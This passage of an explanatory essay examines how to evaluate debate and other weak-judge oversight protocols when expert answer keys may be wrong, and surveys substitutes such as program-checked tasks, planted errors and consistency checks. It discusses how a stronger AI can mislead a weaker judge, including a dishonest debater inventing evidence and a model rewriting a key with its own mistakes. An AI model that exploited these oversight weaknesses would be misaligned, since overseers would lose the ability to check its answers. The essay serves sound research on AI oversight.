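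The weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, had little influence on the result. The consultants agreed in at least 96% of cases, and the judge accepted their shared answer in 605 of 607. The 62.1% therefore mostly measures how often two strong models settle on the answer in the key. Jiang and colleagues call this outcome "truth consensus", and call agreement on a wrong answer an "agreement trap". If the key is wrong and the consultants settle on the right answer, their agreement is scored as a trap.

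The consultants' confidence doesn't help much in telling a real trap from a faulty key. Jiang and colleagues counted "high" confidence as 0.75 and scored confidence by its squared distance from the outcome, so lower scores are better. A consultant who always reported high confidence would score 0.06 when its answer matched the key and 0.56 when it didn't. The actual scores were 0.07 to 0.14 for matches and 0.41 to 0.55 for mismatches. Jiang and colleagues describe the consultants as well calibrated when they kept or adopted the correct answer, but the scores mostly show that the consultants were confident whether or not their answers matched the key.

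### Keeping only disputed questions

Jiang and colleagues kept a question only if exactly one of the two consultants' first answers matched the key. This left 620 cases across the two pairs. The filter makes sense for this experiment because consultants who agree have nothing to debate, but it can also raise the share of questions with a faulty key.

Here is a hypothetical example with 1,000 questions:

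| | Sound key | Faulty key |
|---|---|---|
| Questions before the filter | 900 | 100 |
| Chance of passing | 20% | 50% |
| Questions after the filter | 180 | 50 |

The faulty share rises from 10% to 50 ÷ 230, or about 22%. These pass rates are invented but not unreasonable. If two models are each right on 89% of the sound questions and their errors are independent, exactly one will match the key on 2 × 0.89 × 0.11, or about 20%, of them. On a faulty question, each model may have about an even chance of making the question writer's mistake, in which case exactly one will match the key about half the time.

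Better models could have the opposite effect. If each consultant makes the writer's mistake only one time in ten, exactly one of the two will match the key on 18% of faulty questions (2 × 0.1 × 0.9). Faulty questions would make up 9% of those that pass the filter, slightly less than before, because both consultants would miss the key on most faulty questions and the filter would remove them.

Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, measured how much a filter can concentrate errors, using photographs instead of exam questions. People have relabelled ImageNet's 50,000 validation photographs twice, and one of these efforts found that 11.1% of the original labels were wrong. Guo kept only the photographs that all 66 classifiers in one group appeared to get wrong. Of the 1,892 that remained, 61% of those with a definite new label had been mislabelled. The general rule is:

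faulty share after = faulty share before × share of faulty items that pass ÷ share of all items that pass

For the 1,000 questions, this is 0.10 × 0.50 ÷ 0.23 = 0.22. In Guo's experiment, only about a fifth of the mislabelled photographs passed the filter. They still made up most of the photographs that passed, because fewer than 2% of the correctly labelled ones did.

Jiang and colleagues' filter instead removes any question that both consultants miss. It is also much less strict than requiring 66 failures. When Guo kept the photographs that a single classifier missed, 28% of them were mislabelled.

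Guo also found that a filter can concentrate errors less than expected. Another image test was built using a classifier that could choose from only 200 of ImageNet's 1,000 categories. When Guo applied the same restriction to photographs from those categories, 24% of the labels left after filtering were wrong, although a curve fitted to other filters had predicted 60%. Multiple-choice questions also restrict the possible answers, so filtering them may also concentrate errors less. Guo's results make the concern about Jiang and colleagues' filter plausible, but we can't infer from them how many of the 620 cases are faulty.

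Researchers can concentrate a key's errors in a subset of questions without deliberately filtering. Kenton and colleagues reported separately how judges did when a consultant had chosen the wrong answer. On the tasks where judge and consultant had the same text, the consultant's choice matched the key on 84% of questions. If the key were wrong on 5% of questions and the consultant right on all of those, 5 of every 16 choices marked wrong would be right. A judge who accepted them would look gullible. Debate's main advantage in that experiment was that judges rejected more of the debater's wrong choices, so that advantage depends on the questions where a faulty key matters most.

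### Could faulty keys explain the result?

Suppose the key was wrong in 22% of Jiang and colleagues' cases, and the consultant whose answer didn't match the key was right in all of them. If the key's errors were independent of the judge's, they would have shrunk the measured advantage of disagreement resolution to about 57% of its true size, so the measured 12.9 points would correspond to a real advantage of about 23 points.

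Shared errors could instead have created the advantage. If the two protocols were equally good on sound questions, disagreement resolution's rate of matching the key on the faulty ones would have to be about 59 points higher than debate's (12.9 ÷ 0.217) to produce the overall result. This could happen if cooperating consultants tend to settle on the conventional answer, but the difference would be extreme. For GPT-4o and Claude, the average advantage was only 4.3 points, which a 20-point difference on the faulty questions would be enough to produce.

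Jiang and colleagues acknowledge part of the problem, noting that a well-defined true answer is harder to guarantee when the disagreements arise naturally. They suggest an experiment in which researchers assign the consultants' positions and control which one is correct.

One consultant in each pair was usually stronger, so the researchers also tested whether this imbalance explained the result. They removed questions at random until each consultant's first answers were right about half the time. Disagreement resolution still won in 11 of 12 combinations, so the imbalance probably wasn't the cause. This check can't detect faulty keys, because they used the same keys to decide which consultant was right.

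A more direct test would have specialists answer random samples of the questions the filter kept and the questions it removed, without seeing the key or the models' answers. In the hypothetical example, 22% of the kept questions and 6.5% of the removed ones are faulty. Samples of 100 from each group would usually reveal a difference that large, if the specialists themselves made few errors.

Checking HLE would take less work, because Zhai and colleagues have already sorted all of its questions into verified, revised and uncertain groups. Researchers could look up the HLE questions that passed the filter, set aside the uncertain ones and mark the existing verdicts against the revised answers. They would need to repeat the debates only where the wording of a question had changed. Some of the revised answers may also be wrong, though.

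### Repairing a key with the models under test

Having an AI model look for errors in the key and asking specialists to check only what it flags saves money, but the model won't flag a mistake it shares with the key. If the auditing model is the same kind as the one under supervision, the repaired key will still contain the errors that favour the supervised model.

Suppose a key for 1,000 two-answer questions has 100 errors. Models A and B are each right on 850 questions. Model A makes the same mistake as the key on 40 of the faulty questions, and Model B makes none of the key's mistakes. The researchers flag every question on which Model A disagrees with the key, and experts correct all the real errors among them:

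| | Original key | Repaired key |
|---|---|---|
| Errors in the key | 100 | 40 |
| Model A's score | 83% | 89% |
| Model B's score | 75% | 81% |

The repair removes 60 errors and makes the key 96% accurate. But Model A still appears 8 points better than an equally accurate model, and its score goes from two points below its true accuracy of 85% to four points above.

A faulty answer key is an especially serious problem when testing a weak-judge protocol, because the test is meant to show whether the judge can notice when a stronger system is wrong. If the key contains the same mistake as the stronger system, a judge who accepts the mistake gets a point, and a judge who rejects it loses one. Letting the stronger system rewrite the key without expert review would be worse, because it could replace correct answers with its own mistakes.

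Guo found that AI auditors can miss many errors. A person who labelled a sample from ImageNet-A, a set of photographs chosen because a classifier failed on them, judged 10% of the original labels wrong. Two AI models that could read images found only 4% and missed most of the errors the person had found. Because only one person did the labelling, some of that 10% could be the person's own mistakes.

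In one test in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), experts scored only 15 of the 54 pieces of software. A model calibrated against those experts labelled the other 39, and every AI judge in the study came from the same family of models. The paper acknowledges that its agreement figures mostly measure agreement with a model's labels.

Using a model from another company may help, since it may not make all the same mistakes. Gemini judges rated GPT-3.5's debating lower than Kenton and colleagues expected from its general ability, and the researchers speculated that judges may favour models from their own family. But models from different companies are trained on much of the same text, so they can still make some of the same mistakes.

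*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) reports that most evaluation systems treat AI judges' verdicts as ground truth or apply rough corrections, such as combining several prompts or repeated answers. These corrections reduce random variation, but a model that has learned a misconception will usually repeat it. The paper proposes including the judge's true and false positive rates in the calculation. However, if researchers estimate those rates from another model's labels, they could reintroduce the same errors.

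Experts can find some of the shared errors by also checking questions that the auditor did not flag. In the example with 1,000 questions, Model A agreed with the original key on 830, and the key was wrong on 40 of those. Experts who checked a random 100 of the 830 would find about five errors on average, unless they had learned the same misconception.

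## How can a protocol be tested without an expert answer key?

Researchers who don't trust an expert answer key can test a weak judge on questions where something else, such as a computer program, a text or a later event, determines the right answer. They can also plant a fault and see whether the judge finds it. If nothing determines the answer, they can look for verdicts that contradict each other, or ask specialists which options are wrong.

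### Tasks a program can mark

Elasky and colleagues tested debate on 976 competitive programming problems and 120 grid puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning. A program counts as correct if it passes a set of hidden tests, and a puzzle answer counts as correct if it exactly matches the hidden grid.

In their version of debate, a proposer writes a solution and defends it, and a critic says whether it agrees and why. Neither has to defend a position it thinks is false. A weaker model then judges whether the solution is correct. The consultancy baseline is the same but has no critic.

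They scored the judges by macro-F1 because a judge who approves everything can still have high accuracy. If 70 of 100 solutions are correct, that judge is 70% accurate. Macro-F1 is the average of two F1 scores, one for correct solutions and one for incorrect ones. The first combines the share of the judge's approvals that are right with the share of correct solutions the judge approves, and the second does the same for rejections and incorrect solutions. The judge who approves everything scores 0.82 on the first and 0 on the second, for a macro-F1 of 0.41.

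The table shows how often each model solved the tasks alone, and how much debate raised the judge's macro-F1 over consultancy, with 95% confidence intervals:

| Debaters | Judge | Task | Debater alone | Judge alone | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | 73.7% | 65.2% | 14.0 (10.5 to 17.8) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 62.5% | 12.5% | 14.0 (6.1 to 22.7) |
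| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 60.5% | 28.8% | 15.7 (6.2 to 25.8) |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Programming | 67.7% | 59.0% | 1.4 (−0.9 to 3.7) |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Programming | 65.2% | 52.0% | −0.2 (−3.4 to 3.1) |

The experiment could easily have missed a gain smaller than 3 to 5 points in the last two pairings, but it rules out gains similar to those in the other three.

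A bigger gap in solving ability didn't make debate more helpful. Debate helped a lot with Qwen3.5-122B, whose solve rate was only 8.5 points above its judge's, but didn't help with Qwen3.5-35B, which had a 13-point lead. Elasky and colleagues propose instead that the critic must have a "usable advantage", which requires the critic to be better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, and the judge to check the critic's claims rather than just summarise them.

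In the two pairings without a gain, the critic was no better than the judge at this. The judges also checked less when a critic took part. Among the correct verdicts that the researchers reviewed, gpt-oss-20B had worked through the problem itself in 82% of consultancies but only 31% of debates. For Qwen3-4B, the figures were 67% and 53%. The other three judges did so at least 88% of the time in both formats.

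Because both requirements failed in the same two pairings, the experiment can't show whether either one matters alone. Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that five pairings are too few to establish a general rule, and that they can't fully separate the critic's advantage from differences in the models' overall ability.

The gain was also smaller when the judge did better without a critic. The original instructions told the judge to treat the proposer's defence as biased. With simpler instructions, Qwen3.5-35B did better in consultancies, and the gain fell from 14.0 points to 7.3. When the researchers kept the original instructions but used Qwen3.5-122B as the judge, the gain fell to 3.3 points. The judges' scores after a debate barely changed in either case. Most of the benefit came from the critic's opening statement, and further rounds of argument added nothing measurable.

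Judges have to check the critic's claims, so it is doubtful that these gains would carry over to some fuzzier tasks, which Elasky and colleagues did not test. If a critic claims that a program fails on a particular input, a judge can work through that input. A judge has no similar way to check whether finding a cancer three months sooner is worth a small risk of a collapsed lung.

### When the program is wrong

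A program that marks answers can also be wrong, because somebody has to write its tests. In earlier experiments on BigCodeBench, a set of 1,140 programming tasks, the same researchers found that debate seemed to make judges much worse. After a debate, judges approved 90% of the programs that failed the tests, compared with 30% when they saw only the program.

The researchers blamed the tasks. One task required a series whose length equaled the number of days in a date range, counting both the start and end dates. From 1 to 10 January that is ten days, but the test's answer was nine. Both debaters wrote programs that returned ten, and the judge approved them, but they failed the test.

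An AI-based review then flagged at least one problem in 646 of the tasks (57%), most often an instruction with more than one reasonable reading. The figure is rough because the researchers' comparison with a stronger model covered only five transcripts, but the review also found nine of ten faults that users had already reported publicly. If the explanation is right, a faulty key made debate look worse than no debate at all. Rerunning the same debates on the repaired tasks would be a good test of that explanation.

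Marking only the final answer can also hide gaps in the reasoning. In trial debates on mathematics, the proposer reached the right number for one problem by assuming, without proof, which sequence was optimal, and the critic accepted the assumption. A program would mark the answer correct even though nobody had checked the step it depended on, so Elasky and colleagues left such problems out of their main experiments.

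### Hiding a text from the judge

Researchers can withhold information the judge needs, instead of finding questions that are too hard for the judge. Michael and colleagues ran debates about short stories that only the debaters could read. The debaters could show the judge short quotations, which the software confirmed were genuine, and an average debate revealed 3.5% of the text. Careful readers can write the answer key for such a test without specialist knowledge.

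Even this carefully filtered key had faults. After each debate, the researchers asked the debaters whether the official answer was correct. The debaters rated about 10% of the answers as completely arguable and 3% as probably or definitely wrong. Michael and colleagues used these ratings to estimate an accuracy ceiling of about 92.5%, though it could be higher because debaters can sometimes guess which answer the question writer intended. The instructions also told judges to look for the answer the writer had marked as correct, so a judge could earn credit by guessing the writer's mistake.

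Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, repeated the test with AI debaters and both human and AI judges:

| Judge | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| AI model | 48% | 54% | 76% |

They also made debaters and consultants more persuasive by generating several arguments and keeping the one that another model preferred. This made AI judges more accurate in debates but less accurate with consultants. The result is encouraging for debate because selecting for persuasiveness helped the debater with the right answer more than the one with the wrong answer.

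But a judge who lacks a text is different from one who lacks expertise. Anyone who can read could answer the questions if they had the story, and a quotation from the right page may be enough to settle an answer. An untrained judge who has the full lung scan still can't tell whether the nodule looks suspicious. Radiologists learn this from thousands of earlier scans, and a quotation can't give the judge that skill.

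Khan and colleagues acknowledge that their experts and non-experts differed only in access to information. They also expect that debate would fail in this setting without verified quotations, because a dishonest debater could invent a different story. Specialists often rely on knowledge that no single source can verify. This may partly explain why Kenton and colleagues found that debate offered little or no benefit over unaided judges when the judge had the same information as the debaters.

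Hiding a text from the judge doesn't always remove the need for expert labels. Kenton and colleagues included a version of GPQA in which only the debaters could read an article explaining the answer. This gave the judge an artificial disadvantage, but the answer key still came from the specialists who wrote GPQA.

### Waiting for the outcome

Experts can disagree about a question that will later have a clear answer. Two economists may disagree about whether a country will enter a recession next year, and by the following year the official figures will show who was right. Researchers could have two AI systems debate the question now, record the judge's probability, and score it when the figures come out.

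Bowkis and colleagues suggest avoiding the wait by using research completed after the AI system's training data ends. The researchers know how an experiment turned out, but the system can't have read about it. They propose having non-experts work on such problems with AI help, and measuring which team structures and review methods reproduce the correct results. They also suggest giving an AI system the notes and code from partway through a completed project and comparing how well it and human researchers continue the work. They don't report results for any of these proposals.

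One difficulty is that few completed research projects postdate a recent model's training. An older model leaves more projects to choose from, but it will be weaker, which matters if the aim is to learn how to supervise strong models. A published conclusion can also be wrong. A test built from physics papers of 1880 would have penalised a judge who doubted the aether. Measurements are therefore safer to use than interpretations, although experts disagree more about interpretations.

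Forecasting tests also need many events. Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening. A judge who says 70% has an expected squared error of 0.21, and a judge who says 60% has one of 0.22. If every event were like this, researchers would need about 660 of them for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. The events would also have to be unrelated, because ten forecasts that depend on one election provide little more evidence than a single forecast.

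Bowkis and colleagues want to use related events to test whether an AI system combines uncertain claims properly. If ten claims are each 90% likely, the chance that all ten are true is 35% if they are independent and 90% if they all depend on the same fact. A system that ignores the connection will badly underestimate this chance, and later events can reveal the error without an expert judging the system's reasoning.

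Some predictions can't be checked because the outcome is never observed. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) gives the example of predicting whether a suspect will commit another crime. If the court keeps the suspect in jail, nobody finds out whether the suspect would have committed one if released.

### Planting an error

A researcher who changes a correct step in a proof to an incorrect one knows where the fault is. One of the nine tasks in the 2024 experiments by Kenton and colleagues worked roughly like this, using artificial logic problems whose wrong answers were altered versions of the right ones.

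Bowkis and colleagues propose a more realistic version, in which a red team has an AI system hide errors in a collection of research papers. A blue team then looks for the errors with AI help. The researchers would record which kinds of errors go undetected under each review method, and how serious they are. This would test the judge on the kind of material experts review.

The planted errors could also help estimate how many real ones the papers contain. Suppose the red team plants 50 errors and the blue team finds 30 of them, or 60%, along with 12 that nobody planted. If real errors are as easy to find as planted ones, the papers contain about 12 ÷ 0.6 = 20 real errors, 8 of which are still undiscovered. Experts would still need to confirm that the 12 are errors. Otherwise, a valid objection that the red team didn't expect may look like a false alarm.

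People can only plant errors that they would recognise as errors. Radiologists who all wrongly believe that hazy nodules are harmless would not plant that belief as a mistake. If one of them changed a report from "harmless" to "cancerous", the planted "error" would be a correction, and the test would penalise a judge who accepted it. Planted errors can therefore show a lot about how well a protocol catches slips and faulty reasoning, but little about how well it catches mistakes that experts share.

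Altered text may also be easier to spot than a natural mistake because it conflicts with the surrounding text. An author who misunderstands a method will usually misunderstand it the same way throughout the paper.

### Looking for contradictions

Fluri and colleagues start from the fact that answers to related questions must be consistent. If a model gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the World Cup, it must give Argentina at least a 50% chance of surviving the group stage. If it gives only a 40% chance of surviving, at least one of the two forecasts is wrong, though we can't tell which. In general, a check needs questions related in a way that guarantees a relationship between their true answers.

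Researchers first looked for contradictions in the evaluations of Leela Chess Zero, a chess program that plays far better than any person. No person can reliably say whether its evaluation of a difficult position is right, but rotating a board without pawns or castling doesn't change who is winning. On a scale from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win, Leela's evaluation changed by more than 0.25 after rotation in 0.6% of 200,000 such positions. A search designed to find contradictions found up to nine times as many as random sampling.

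They also asked GPT-4 to forecast future events. The table shows how often its answers broke three rules by a wide margin, before and after the researchers told it to write down the opposite of each question and answer both together:

| Rule | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| The chances of an event and its opposite add up to 100% | 10.9% | 2.9% |
| Rewording a question doesn't change the answer | 12.5% | 17.3% |
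| The chances of two events, and of each given the other, fit together | 58.8% | 68.6% |

The instruction fixed most of the violations it targeted, but the others didn't improve. So a developer who trains a model to pass one check can't assume that its answers have become consistent in general.

A model can pass every check in the table without being accurate. One that answers 50% to every question passes all three, though its forecasts are useless. Fluri and colleagues warn that a model may make errors even if no contradictions are found.

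The same idea can put a lower limit on a weak judge's error rate. Suppose researchers run two debates on each of 100 claims, one on whether the claim is true and one on whether it is false. If the judge gives contradictory verdicts on 20 claims, exactly one verdict in each of those pairs is wrong, so at least 20 of the 200 verdicts are wrong, or 10%. The true error rate could be as high as 90%, because the judge could be wrong both times about the other 80 claims. A change in the protocol that removes the 20 contradictions might make the judge more accurate, but it could also make the judge wrong both times about those claims.

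Consistency checks can work even where experts disagree about the answer. People disagree about who should get bail, for example, but hardly anyone thinks an extra crime should count in a suspect's favour. In another experiment, Fluri and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 whether to grant bail to 1,560 suspects, then changed the suspects' criminal records and asked again. In 78 cases (5%), the model refused bail to a suspect but granted it to the same suspect with a worse record.

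### Ruling out wrong answers

Sometimes an expert can't give the right answer but can confidently reject a wrong one. In *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision*, Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) give the example of a cardiologist who can rule out heart disease without knowing what illness the patient has. They call a rejected option a complementary label.

Their method needs multiple-choice questions and a specialist for each option. For each question, the researchers choose an option at random and ask its specialist whether that option is correct. A yes gives them an ordinary label, and a no gives them a complementary label, which only rules that option out.

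A judge who is right never chooses a correctly rejected option. With K options, a judge who is wrong has chosen one of K − 1 wrong options, and the specialist rejected one of these at random, so the two coincide one time in K − 1. The judge's accuracy is therefore:

accuracy = 1 − (K − 1) × share of questions on which the judge chose the rejected option

Suppose there are four options and the judge chooses the rejected one on 8% of questions after a debate and 12% after a consultancy. The estimated accuracy is 1 − 3 × 0.08 = 76% for debate and 1 − 3 × 0.12 = 64% for consultancy. Researchers can compare the two protocols without knowing the right answer to any of these questions.

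A rejection carries less information than an answer, so matching the precision of ordinary labels takes 1 + (K − 2) ÷ accuracy times as many complementary labels, where K is the number of options. That is about 3.6 times as many for four options and an accuracy of 76%, but 71 times as many for 16 options and an accuracy of 20%. In a test on GPQA, Yin and colleagues used 120 complementary labels and got an average estimate of 59.2%, close to the 59.5% from the full key. But a single run had a standard error of about nine points, so the closeness was partly luck. They got more stable estimates by combining complementary labels with a smaller number of ordinary ones.

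The option must be chosen at random. If specialists chose which option to reject, they would probably choose the most obviously wrong one. The judge would rarely pick that option, so the formula would overestimate the judge's accuracy.

The formula also assumes that specialists never reject the right answer. Suppose there are four options and each specialist fails to recognise their own disease 10% of the time. About 3.2% of the rejections will then be wrong. A perfect judge will choose the rejected option on those questions, so the formula will give an accuracy of only 90%. A judge who repeats those wrong rejections, and makes no other mistakes, will appear to be 100% accurate.

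Yin and colleagues didn't test how often real specialists make this mistake, because they generated all their complementary labels from known answers. Specialists may well agree more about what isn't in their field than about the final diagnosis, but somebody would have to measure it. The method also can't help with questions that have only two options, such as whether to do a biopsy or wait, because rejecting one option is the same as choosing the other. Many tests of debate use such questions.

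### Choosing a substitute

The substitutes differ in how certain they make the answer and in how closely they resemble the contested judgements that weak judges would eventually face:

| Substitute | Certainty of the answer | Resemblance to contested expert judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-checkable tasks | High for exact matches, lower when the tests may be faulty | Low, because a check can settle most disputes |
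| Hidden information | Fairly high, if careful readers agree | Low, because the judge lacks a text and not a skill |
| Later outcomes | High for recorded events, lower for published conclusions | High, because experts often disagree beforehand |
| Planted errors | High, if the original was correct | Medium, because the material can be realistic but the tester must recognise the error |
| Consistency checks | Certain that an answer is wrong, but not which one | High, because the checks can use disputed questions |
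| Complementary labels | As high as the reliability of the specialists' rejections | Medium, because they use real specialties but assume one right option |

Later outcomes do best on the two measures together, but they arrive slowly and can't settle every kind of dispute. If two radiologists agree about the chance of cancer but disagree about how much risk the patient should accept, the biopsy result won't show which of them gave better advice. Consistency checks are the only substitute in the table that can still find a fault in a case like this. For example, they could show that a judge recommends a biopsy for one patient but not for an otherwise identical patient with a higher chance of cancer.
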